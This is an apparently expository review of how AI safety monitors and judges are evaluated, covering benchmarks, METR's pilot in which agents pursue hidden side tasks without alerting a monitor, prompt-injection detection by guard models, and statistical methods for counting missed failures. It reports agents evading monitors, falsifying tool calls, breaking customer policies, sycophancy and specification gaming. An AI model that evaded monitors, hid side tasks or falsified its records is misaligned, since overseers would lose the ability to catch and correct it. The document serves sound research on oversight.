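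Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement about safety. Reviewers may misunderstand the task, for example by judging a whole conversation when they were told to judge only the AI's reply, in which case they need better training. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on offensive language leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it, in which case the policy should be clarified. Or reviewers may hold different values, in which case someone has to decide how to take their views into account. A majority vote treats all three causes alike. Ambiguous policies and differing values are also hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

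Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each reviewer's past labels to find out which cause applies without asking reviewers to explain themselves. Each model predicts an "unsafe" label from the presence of concepts such as ammunition, and comparing the models shows which concepts matter to each reviewer. The models predicted more than 80% of AI reviewers' labels correctly. On DICES, a set of human safety ratings, they revealed unclear instructions and systematic differences between demographic groups.

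It is uncertain how far a written policy reduces disagreement in practice. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which giving people a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement, and another in which expert moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 sessions in which AI agents handled airline and retail customers under written policies. They found compliance with the policy comparatively hard to agree on, and 62 sessions went to adjudication. The reviewers in *AURA-Eval*, who had practiced with the rubric and had its definitions on screen throughout, agreed more about the safety of agent actions. *AURA-Eval* also records the individual labels separately from the final ones, so testers can score a monitor against either.

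### Whether monitors follow the policy

Writing a policy gives testers clear labels, but a monitor may not apply that policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with the standard definition as with no definition, so a good score under a standard policy is little evidence that a judge is using it.

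Most of the judges correctly applied an unfamiliar rule unrelated to real safety concerns, under which only ball sports were unsafe. They also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers kept the altered safety definitions but asked them to sort items into "A" and "B", without mentioning safety. This suggests the judges could apply the new definitions but tended to keep to a boundary learned in training. This tendency may be weaker for rules about disabling software tests, which probably conflict less with that training.

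Using AI models as reviewers is also harder to justify in contested cases. Three models that agree on a label may have learned to draw the line in the same place because their training was similar, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree or that the policy supports the label.

Im found a related problem with agents. In 11 of the labeled sessions, the agent changed a customer's records when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. An AI judge passed at least 10 of the 11, with or without the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document. When given the document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the sessions that the human reviewers considered correct. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely.

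A more direct test of whether a monitor follows its policy would label the same cases under two versions of the policy and score the monitor only on cases where the correct verdict changes. A monitor that ignores the policy will give the same verdict on a case under both versions, so it will be right exactly half the time, however well it scores on the full set under either version.

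## Whether catching blatant failures predicts catching subtle ones

The first three views can disagree about Monitors A and B because A is better on blatant failures and B on subtle ones. If monitors that did better on blatant failures always did better on subtle ones too, the three views would rank monitors in nearly the same order, because a monitor with a higher catch rate in every stratum, at the same false-alarm rate, scores higher under any weighting. Testers could then rank monitors on blatant failures alone, which are easy to collect and label. If the two skills are separate, an overall score can hide a large gap between a monitor's catch rates on blatant and subtle failures.

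There are many possibilities between these extremes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across monitors, between skill at catching blatant failures and skill at catching subtle ones. If both skills follow a normal distribution, the chance that the better of two randomly chosen monitors on blatant failures is also the better one on subtle failures is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The chance that the better of two monitors at catching blatant failures is also better at catching subtle ones is 50% when the correlation $\rho$ between the two abilities is 0, 67% when it is 0.5 and 86% when it is 0.9. Even at a correlation of 0.9, ranking monitors by how well they catch blatant failures would misorder about one pair in seven, and a larger share of the closely matched pairs that companies usually have to choose between.

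Even if monitors' catch rates on blatant and subtle failures were perfectly correlated, a company could use the blatant rates only to rank monitors on subtle failures. It still couldn't tell whether a monitor that catches 99% of blatant failures catches 70% or 20% of subtle ones, unless someone had measured how the two rates are related.

### From explicit violations to specification gaming

Yang and colleagues designed *AutoMonitor-Bench* to cover failures ranging from explicit to implicit. Its 3,010 cases pair misbehaving responses with benign ones and fall into three categories. The most explicit category has 586 pairs and covers harmful answers and insecure code. Another 481 pairs cover sycophancy and bias, where the misleading cue might be a user's confident but wrong suggestion, and the remaining 438 cover specification gaming. They tested 22 monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open models,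 mostly inexpensive.

Average miss rates were low for explicit violations, high for sycophancy and in between for specification gaming, where monitors differed widely. Yang and colleagues had described specification gaming as the hardest category to detect. Monitors often flagged benign responses in the explicit category but rarely in the sycophancy category, so they may have caught more explicit violations partly because they were readier to flag anything on those subjects. Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced their misses on explicit violations but sharply increased their false alarms.

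The categories also differ in much more than subtlety. The sycophancy cases come from moral questions, mathematics and science, and a monitor may have to solve the problem itself to see that the answer is wrong. Difficulty varies widely even within the explicit category. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, missed 17% of the harmful answers but 59% of the insecure code, and those two rates span almost the full range of its miss rates across the benchmark. Averages by category also can't show whether the same monitors do best in each category.

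Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B as a monitor to see how far its new skills would carry over. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms. On specification gaming in code, its miss rate rose from 49% to 86%, which they interpret as negative transfer. But its false-alarm rate there fell from 35% to 6%, so the model had also become much more reluctant to flag anything. Peirce's measure, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, takes both changes into account. In percentage points, it gives:

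| Failures in the test | Before training | Trained on insecure code | Trained on sycophantic answers | Trained on sycophantic solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 12 | 97 | 12 | 8 |
| Harmful answers | 32 | 34 | 5 | 22 |
| Sycophantic answers | 41 | 41 | 29 | 74 |
| Sycophantic solutions to reasoning problems | 32 | 31 | 13 | 92 |
| Specification gaming in code | 16 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Specification gaming in questions | 56 | 53 | 35 | 58 |

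Training on insecure code made the model nearly perfect at detecting insecure code but didn't improve its other scores, which stayed about the same. The largest change in those scores, an 8-point fall on specification gaming in code, is within the margin of error for roughly 150 pairs.

After training on sycophantic answers, the model's miss rates fell on all six kinds of failure, to between 1% and 21%, but its false-alarm rates rose to between 64% and 93%. By Peirce's measure, it was no better than the untrained model on any of the six. A monitor that flags more answers will catch more failures, both blatant and subtle, so a correlation between raw catch rates may reflect how readily monitors flag rather than how skilled they are.

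The last column shows that monitors can swap ranks as A and B do. The model trained on sycophantic solutions scores 92 on them and 8 on insecure code, while the one trained on insecure code scores 31 on sycophantic solutions and 97 on insecure code. Both started as the same small model and differ only in their training examples. Large general models have learned from much broader data, and their scores may be less uneven. Even in this experiment, training on 153,581 examples of everything except specification gaming raised the score on each of the two specification-gaming tests by 7 points, a modest gain compared with the 86-point gain on insecure code.

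### METR's pilot with side tasks

METR's pilot study, published in January 2026, more closely resembles the monitoring of real agents. METR gave each agent a main task, such as a programming exercise, and an unrelated side task to complete without alerting the monitor. The monitor received the main task and the transcript but not the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than the main task. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only the main task. The six main tasks would take a person between two minutes and several hours, and the nine side tasks between ten seconds and two hours.

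OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as the monitor, caught nearly all runs with the most conspicuous side tasks, such as running a program that searches a computer for security holes or solving a two-hour puzzle. The few of these it missed scored just below the threshold for flagging. Its other misses tended to be runs in which the agent needed only one small visible step, such as writing a short answer to a file, so its near-perfect catch rate on conspicuous side tasks didn't carry over to one-step tasks.

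Subtle failures, as defined so far, are clear once someone has examined them fully, and some of the one-step cases may not meet that definition. If an agent works out an answer internally and writes down a single number, the transcript may not contain enough evidence for anyone to identify the failure. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to identify such runs, and plans to test them separately from side tasks that leave a visible trace, which a perfect monitor could always catch.

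Giving a monitor the agent's reasoning can supply evidence that is missing from the actions. When GPT-5 was the agent, the average catch rate across monitors was 52% without the agent's reasoning and 80% with it, according to METR's corrected figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning METR had only as summaries, the rate rose from 72% to 78%. A failure that is subtle from the actions alone can therefore be fairly obvious when the monitor also has the reasoning.

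What counts as blatant also depends on the monitor. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, put the probability at zero for a run in which the agent downloaded and ran the security-hole program. GPT-4o identified the same program in another run but judged that it could be part of the main task. METR found that monitors relatively often identified an action but failed to treat it as suspicious. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode made a similar mistake in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined. Blatant failures test this kind of judgement poorly, because few of them have a plausible innocent explanation.

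The pilot offers some support for a shared ability. Models with longer time horizons (METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete) did better as monitors. But part of that trend arose because some transcripts were too long for the older models to read, and METR counted these as if the monitor had found nothing suspicious. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fewer than 4% for most other monitors.

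METR found no convincing link between the length of the main or side task and how easy a run was to monitor, though it had too few tasks to rule one out. It also notes that it had not optimised the agents or monitors for their roles, and that most side tasks took only a few steps. With about 120 innocent runs, roughly six determined each threshold, and 95% intervals for the results were up to about 50 points wide. The contrast between conspicuous and one-step side tasks is plausible, but the pilot doesn't establish how large it is.

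### Guard models on an unfamiliar subject

A guard model's catch rate can fall steeply from one test to another even when its false-alarm rate barely changes. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on a curated set of 60 agent actions, and the model flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the innocent actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions and 10% of ordinary user requests. With only 35 injected instructions, the 95% interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%.

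The blatant and subtle violations also differed in subject, so subtlety alone may not explain why the model caught the first and missed the second. Llama Guard 3 was trained to recognise harmful content, such as instructions for violence. An injected instruction to send a payment contains nothing harmful in itself, and is a violation only because someone other than the user gave it.

The monitor also lacked the information it needed, because Ray's AgentDojo test presented each instruction without indicating whether it came from the user or from another source, such as an email the agent had opened. General models prompted to act as monitors also did worse on this test than on the curated set, although they were not specialised in harmful content. Two Qwen models fell from AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.998 on the curated set to about 0.81.

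A second experiment by Ray shows how much the missing information matters. It used 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted source in the other. A monitor that saw only the action would rank the untrusted-source case as riskier 50% of the time, counting ties as half. When Ray included the source, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ranked that case as riskier 97% of the time, compared with 56% for one with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

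The three models ranked in the same order as on the curated set, where their AUROCs were 0.98, 0.92 and 0.53. But the two larger models were only 0.06 apart on that set and 41 points apart when they had to take account of who gave the instruction. Anyone who chose the 3-billion-parameter model because it was cheaper and almost as good on the curated set would have lost nearly all ability to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

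Ray also ran seven general models on two further benchmarks, one of injected instructions and one of directly harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B came last on both, with an AUROC of 0.58, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model came second to last on both. The order of the stronger models differed between the benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B tied for first place on injected instructions, at 0.92, but came fifth on harmful tasks, at 0.85. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.70, but with seven models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.95.

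A monitor's miss rate can change even when the subject and difficulty of the cases stay the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as to the style of a model's output, raised safety judges' miss rates by as much as 24 points on the same dataset. That increase is about three-quarters the size of the 31-point gap between Llama Guard 3's two results. Testers who want to measure the effect of subtlety therefore need blatant and subtle cases that match in subject, style and available information.

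### Critics on harder problems

Mathematics makes such matching easier, because researchers can measure how hard a problem is separately from how well a critic checks the solutions. Comparisons between whole benchmarks don't separate the two, but they show how far scores can fall. ProcessBench, an older benchmark, tests whether critics can find the first error in solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three leading models of the time.

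ProcessBench and the harder *Hard2Verify* both score a critic by the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of sound solutions it passes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised critic, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. Qwen ranked higher on both, but Llama's ProcessBench score did not indicate that it would be almost useless on the harder test.

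Llama scored only 2.5 because a harmonic mean is close to zero whenever either rate is close to zero. Its two rates averaged 49.4%, and the two figures together imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues also found that the weaker critics in general marked nearly every step as correct.

*Hard2Verify* differs from ProcessBench in more than the difficulty of its mathematics. Its solutions are much longer, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found that length rises with difficulty even within ProcessBench, from about 260 tokens for grade-school problems to about 760 for olympiad ones. Its marking is also stricter, since a step counts as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification. Scores also depend on what the critic is asked to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second-best critic at judging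 each step but only sixth at identifying the first error. When Pandit and colleagues inferred the first error from its judgements of each step, its score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 on the same solutions.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated some of these influences. They had 15 language models solve problems and then check each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems, the models rejected more correct solutions, often because they had made a mistake while working out their own answer. But wrong solutions were not consistently harder to catch on harder problems.

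The model that wrote the solution had a much larger effect on catch rates. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen critic rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To explain the gap, Zhou and colleagues examined the solutions and found that weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A monitor's catch rate on one agent's failures may therefore be much too high for a stronger successor, even if the tasks haven't changed.

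Zhou and colleagues also found that, across all problems, models that were better at solving problems were better at checking solutions. The correlation was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy in checking levelled off at around 65% as solving ability improved, and in the other subjects it hardly rose at all.

A single ability for checking both easy and hard work could still explain the critics' similar scores on hard problems. If every critic is far too weak for the hard cases, the item response model predicts that all of them will do about equally badly. The critics in this study were GPT-4o and open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger critics' scores might well differ again. But among critics like these, results on the hard cases could not have shown which one was best.

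Critics have improved quickly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compared a new way of checking proofs with a baseline method. Both found about 90% of the errors in *Hard2Verify*, which had been released about seven months earlier, but the new method found significantly more in a set of longer and harder proofs. Scores on *Hard2Verify* therefore no longer showed the gap between the two methods. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, blatant errors hid a similar gap between a weak and a strong model.

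The source of the errors can matter as well as their difficulty. OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a 2024 code critic, on bugs that people had planted and on naturally occurring bugs. Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors in *Hard2Verify* because planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

Reward models provide weaker evidence. These models score answers, and developers use the scores to train other models to give better answers. Researchers usually test reward models by checking whether they prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reported that by May 2025, scores on the popular test RewardBench were so high that it was no longer relevant for the best reward models. On JudgeBench, a harder test, the best reward model was right 64.3% of the time.

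Some reward models may also have scored well on RewardBench because GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for some of the difficult prompts, which favoured models trained on GPT-4's preferences. They would lose that advantage on a test with other labels, whatever its difficulty. *RewardBench 2* (2025) leaves more room for improvement by asking for the correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. It also weights its six subject areas equally, regardless of how many cases each has, as some supporters of the second view would recommend.

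### Is safe behaviour one trait or several?

Researchers have tested for a single underlying ability more directly in models' own behaviour than in monitors. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few traits that could explain why results on different tests rise and fall together.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests mainly reflects a single trait. The study gave requests covering 18 types of harm, in ten languages, to 61 configurations of language models. Models that refused one type generally refused the others. The strongest trait accounted for 7.4 times as much of the variation as the next one, well above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required before treating the results as a single trait. On a second set of requests the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline. The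 61 configurations were variants of only 16 models with different sampling settings, so fewer than 61 were independent.

In another study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the variation in ability, and three explained 77%. They call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, the last of which includes a benchmark of health questions.

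The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first study covered only refusals of harmful requests, and the second also found strong agreement on those. In the second study, two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. By the formula above, the better of two models on one benchmark would also be better on the other about 85% of the time. Refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65, which gives 73%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so a model's strictness barely predicts its truthfulness. Some tension remains, because a third benchmark of harmful requests, AdvBench, fell into the same group as the health questions.

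Neither result applies directly to monitors. A model can refuse to help with a crime without being able to spot the same crime in someone else's transcript. How strictly a model refuses also depends partly on how cautious it is. Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score lower on a test of answering harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A factor analysis of monitors' catch rates could likewise find a single strong trait that is just readiness to flag.

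### What carries over

Large differences in general capability seem to affect how well monitors catch both blatant and subtle failures. The weakest models in Ray's tests were weak on several kinds of violation, METR's older monitors missed even conspicuous side tasks, and better problem-solvers were usually better critics. A test on blatant failures is therefore a reasonable way to rule out poor monitors, provided all the candidates have the same false-alarm rate. A specialised monitor may deserve an exception, because it can fail such a test and still be the best at catching the one kind of failure it was trained on.

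The ranking of closely matched monitors carries over to subtle failures much less reliably, so Monitor A's 9-point lead over Monitor B on blatant failures is poor evidence that A would also lead on subtle ones. The catch rate itself doesn't carry over, and the only way to find out how many subtle failures a monitor catches is to test it on them. Skills learned from one kind of failure may also not transfer to another, even when both involve code.

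A better estimate of the correlation would require many monitors with the same false-alarm rate, tested on blatant and subtle versions of the same failures. With 22 monitors, the number in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.87. The blatant failures would also have to be hard enough for the monitors' scores to differ. If half the variation in scores on blatant failures came from chance, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear to be 0.64, and testers might wrongly conclude that the two skills are largely separate.

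## Whether missed failures can be counted

Calculating a monitor's catch rate requires knowing how many failures it missed. Every case in a test set has a reference label, so testers can count the misses. In real use, people mostly read what the monitor flags, so a missed failure usually stays uncounted in the logs, among thousands of transcripts that contain no failure. This also makes it hard to weight a test by how often each kind of failure occurs, because a kind that no check detects will seem never to occur.

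### What bail decisions leave unknown

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court or commit another crime if released. The court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies how to evaluate predictions when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. If a computer model would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, court records can't show whether the model was right.

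Researchers can leave the jailed defendants out, or they can assume all of them would have failed to appear. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that leaving them out treats their outcomes as missing for reasons unrelated to risk, although judges jailed them because they seemed risky. Assuming they would all have failed to appear treats every decision to jail as correct, so no model could show that a judge had been too strict. Lenders face the same choice, since they learn only whether accepted applicants repay. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that testing a lending model only on accepted applicants can be highly misleading.

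Lakkaraju and colleagues used the differences between judges to avoid filling in the missing outcomes. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The researchers remove those the model ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare the number of failures among the remaining defendants with the number among those the stricter judge released.

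Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to appear, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 fail to appear. From the lenient judge's 90, the model picks the 10 it rates riskiest to detain. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who failed to appear, 12 failures remain, so the model does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The calculation uses only outcomes that a court observed.

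Contraction works only if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that the judges see similar defendants. It can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. It also can't show what would have happened to any of the 10 people jailed by that judge whom the model might have released, so strictly it tests the model as an addition to that judge's decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and sets out formally what can be learned from differences between decision-makers. According to *Man and machine* (2026), one study of bail simulated outcomes under several assumptions for the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

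The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is weighting. If a court released one in ten defendants of some type, researchers can count each released defendant's outcome ten times. But weighting fails when some people have no chance of release, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, which leaves no outcomes to weight, even if the data record everything the judge knew. Weighting also fails if judges act on things the data leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court, because released and jailed defendants with identical records may still differ in risk. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) raises the same objections to weighting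 in neurological prognosis, where nobody ever observes whether some patients would have recovered.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts almost always make the same decision, researchers should treat that decision as the correct label. This may be reasonable for experienced professionals. For monitors, it would label every output that passes all the checks as failure-free, so the number of failures that all the checks missed would be zero by assumption.

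### The same gap in monitoring

When reviewers read only the outputs that score above a monitor's threshold, they produce selective labels. Unflagged outputs have no chance of being labeled, so weighting fails. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) that a model retrained only on cases above such a threshold can end up arbitrarily far from the model that complete labels would have produced. In their proof's example, nine in ten cases fall below the threshold and are never used in retraining.

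Selective labels also favour whichever monitor is already in use. Suppose there were 495 failures, the current monitor caught 400 of them, and the company uses those 400 to test a possible replacement. The replacement catches 380 of the 400, along with 60 of the 95 that the current monitor missed. It is the better monitor, catching 440 failures in total, but it scores 95% on the company's test while the current monitor scores 100%. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

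Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) whether a patient would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors can settle this only with an invasive test, so patients who haven't had the test have no label. For tested patients, the models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers instead checked whether the models predicted serious heart events in the next 30 days, and the AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

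Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors usually order the invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else, such as the symptoms or a blood test, has worried them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore tends to come with other signs of danger, and a model can learn to treat it as a sign of risk. Some of the drop may also come from the change of outcome, since not every missed diagnosis leads to a serious event within 30 days. A monitor trained on transcripts that employees reported after something broke could similarly learn to treat a quiet-looking transcript as a sign of trouble, because such a transcript would be in the data only if there had been trouble elsewhere.

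Contraction suggests a partial solution. A company could run its monitor at a very low threshold for a month and have people review everything it flagged. From those labels, the company could work out how the monitor would have done at any higher threshold, but it would learn nothing about outputs that scored below the low one.

Some failures never reach a monitor. According to GovAI, METR found in a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code and left out calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its internal models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents in that incident also learned to falsify their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. A count of misses among monitored transcripts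 would leave out unmonitored activity, and even a careful reader might not find a failure in a falsified transcript.

### Verification bias and its correction

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. It arises when doctors check the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. It differs from the spectrum effect, which comes from the mix of patients who take the test.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them then had angiography, an invasive artery examination that settles the diagnosis.

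| Scan result | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Doctors checked 30% of the patients with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. Among the patients they checked, the scan's catch rate was 97.5% (195 of 200 patients with the disease), and its false-alarm rate was 86% (232 of 271 patients without it). Both rates are probably too high, because doctors checked so few of the negative scans, which include both the misses and the correct negatives.

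Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the disease is as common in those whom doctors didn't check as in those they did. With $F$ positive results, $U$ negative results, and $p_F$ and $p_U$ the shares of each that turned out on checking to have the disease,

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{F\,p_F}{F\,p_F + U\,p_U}$$

About 650 of the 1,423 patients with positive scans would then have the disease, as would about 144 of the 1,265 with negative scans. The corrected catch rate is 650 out of 794, or 81.9%, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 41%.

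The estimate of 144 missed patients is based on the five whom doctors found, so the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from 68% to 93%. The estimate also depends on the assumption about who was checked. Arifin and Yusof show another method, which lets the decision to check a patient depend on the disease itself and gives a catch rate of 71.2%. Its results imply that about 30% of patients with a negative scan had the disease, although doctors found it in only 11% of those they checked. It is hard to see why doctors would have preferred to check the healthier patients, but the data can't rule it out. With no assumption, the catch rate could be anywhere from 14%, if every unchecked negative scan was a miss and every unchecked positive scan a false alarm, to 99.6%, if the reverse was true.

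### Auditing a random sample

A company can have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, whereas doctors can't easily send a random sample of patients with negative scans for an invasive examination. Random selection gives every transcript a chance of review and makes the assumption behind the Begg-Greenes correction true by design.

Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 400 of the 500 are real failures. On this evidence alone, the catch rate could be anything from 4% to 100%, because nobody has looked at the other 9,500. Reviewers then read 200 of those, chosen at random, and find 2 failures. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 95 failures among all 9,500 unflagged outputs. The estimated catch rate is

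$$\frac{400}{400 + 9{,}500 \times \frac{2}{200}} = \frac{400}{495} \approx 81\%$$

Counting only the failures that reviewers saw would give a catch rate of 400 out of 402, or 99.5%. But two missed failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged outputs that are failures is about 0.12% to 3.6%, which makes the interval for the catch rate roughly 54% to 97%. One more failure in the sample would have lowered the estimate to 74%, and one fewer would have raised it to 89%.

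The audit becomes more expensive as failures become rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of all outputs that are failures, $c$ the catch rate and $\sigma$ the standard error that the company will accept, the number of unflagged outputs to review is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{c^2(1-c)}{\pi\,\sigma^2}$$

provided that the monitor flags only a small share of outputs and reviewers check all of its flags. For a monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a standard error of 3 percentage points:

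| Failures per 10,000 outputs | Unflagged outputs to review | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,800 | 470 hours |
| 200 | 7,100 | 1,200 hours |
| 10 | 142,000 | 24,000 hours |
| 1 | 1.4 million | 240,000 hours |

The rate in the second row is close to the one Zhang found for each of two kinds of severe misbehaviour. Auditing a monitor for either kind would therefore require reading almost as many coding sessions as Zhang's whole dataset contains. For failures that occur once in 10,000 outputs, the work would take more than a hundred people a full year.

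Companies can estimate the number of missed failures with fewer reviews by sampling more heavily from outputs with suspicion scores just below the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 95 missed failures are among the 1,000 most suspicious unflagged outputs. If reviewers read 100 of those and 100 of the other 8,500, then weight the results by the size of each group, the standard error of the estimate is about 45, compared with 67 for 200 outputs chosen at random. Random sampling would need more than twice as many reviews to match that precision. However, this method doesn't help count failures with very low suspicion scores, which may include the most subtle ones.

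A company that only wants to choose between two monitors, A and B, may not need to count the misses. It can run both on the same outputs and have people review everything that either one flags. If reviewers confirm 911 catches by A and 880 by B, A's catch rate is 3.5% higher than B's in relative terms, whether there were 1,000 failures or 5,000. The company can also calculate the expected loss that each monitor avoids, because that depends only on the monitor's catches and false alarms.

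Randomised trials can use similar reasoning. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial that tested whether an algorithm's recommendations improved judges' bail decisions. Nobody could know how the people held on cash bail would have behaved if released on easier terms. But judges saw recommendations only in randomly chosen cases, so the groups with and without recommendations should contain about the same share of people who would have misbehaved. That unknown share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

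This makes comparing two monitors much easier than measuring what share of failures each one misses. A company can learn that monitor A catches more failures than monitor B without learning whether both miss half of them, and it would need to know that before deciding how far to trust an agent.

### What employee reports can reveal

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had flagged. GovAI objected that employees may catch only obvious misbehaviour, in which case the overlap is weaker evidence that the monitor misses very little. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, shows how much difference this makes.

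To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists might catch and tag 400, release them, and later catch another 50. If 40 of the 50 have tags, then about 80% of all the fish are tagged, so the lake has about 500. For a monitor, its confirmed catches are the tagged fish and the employees' reports are the second catch. Suppose the monitor finds 400 failures, employees report 50, and all 50 are also on the monitor's list. The estimated total is

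$$\hat N = \frac{400 \times 50}{50} = 400$$

so the monitor seems to have missed nothing. Even allowing for chance, if the 50 reports were a random sample of all failures, the monitor's catch rate would be at least 93% (the lower end of a 95% interval).

But employees don't come across failures at random. Suppose there are really 495 failures, 380 blatant and 115 subtle. The monitor catches all the blatant ones and 20 of the subtle ones, while employees notice only 50 of the blatant ones. The two lists would look the same, although the monitor has missed 95 failures. They would also look the same if there were 1,150 subtle failures and the monitor still caught only 20.

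More generally, let $e_k$ be the share of failures in stratum $k$ that employees report. If employees and the monitor notice failures independently within each stratum, the catch rate that capture-recapture estimates is, on average,

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,e_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k\,e_k}$$

This estimate equals the true catch rate if employees are equally likely to report failures in every stratum. Otherwise, strata whose failures people notice easily get too much weight. In the opening example's test set, suppose employees report 10% of blatant failures and 1% of subtle ones. Monitor A's estimated catch rate would be 98.1% instead of 91.1%, so its estimated miss rate would be about a fifth of the true rate. B's estimated catch rate would be 89.8% instead of 88.0%. The error is larger for A because its catch rate drops more between blatant and subtle failures than B's does.

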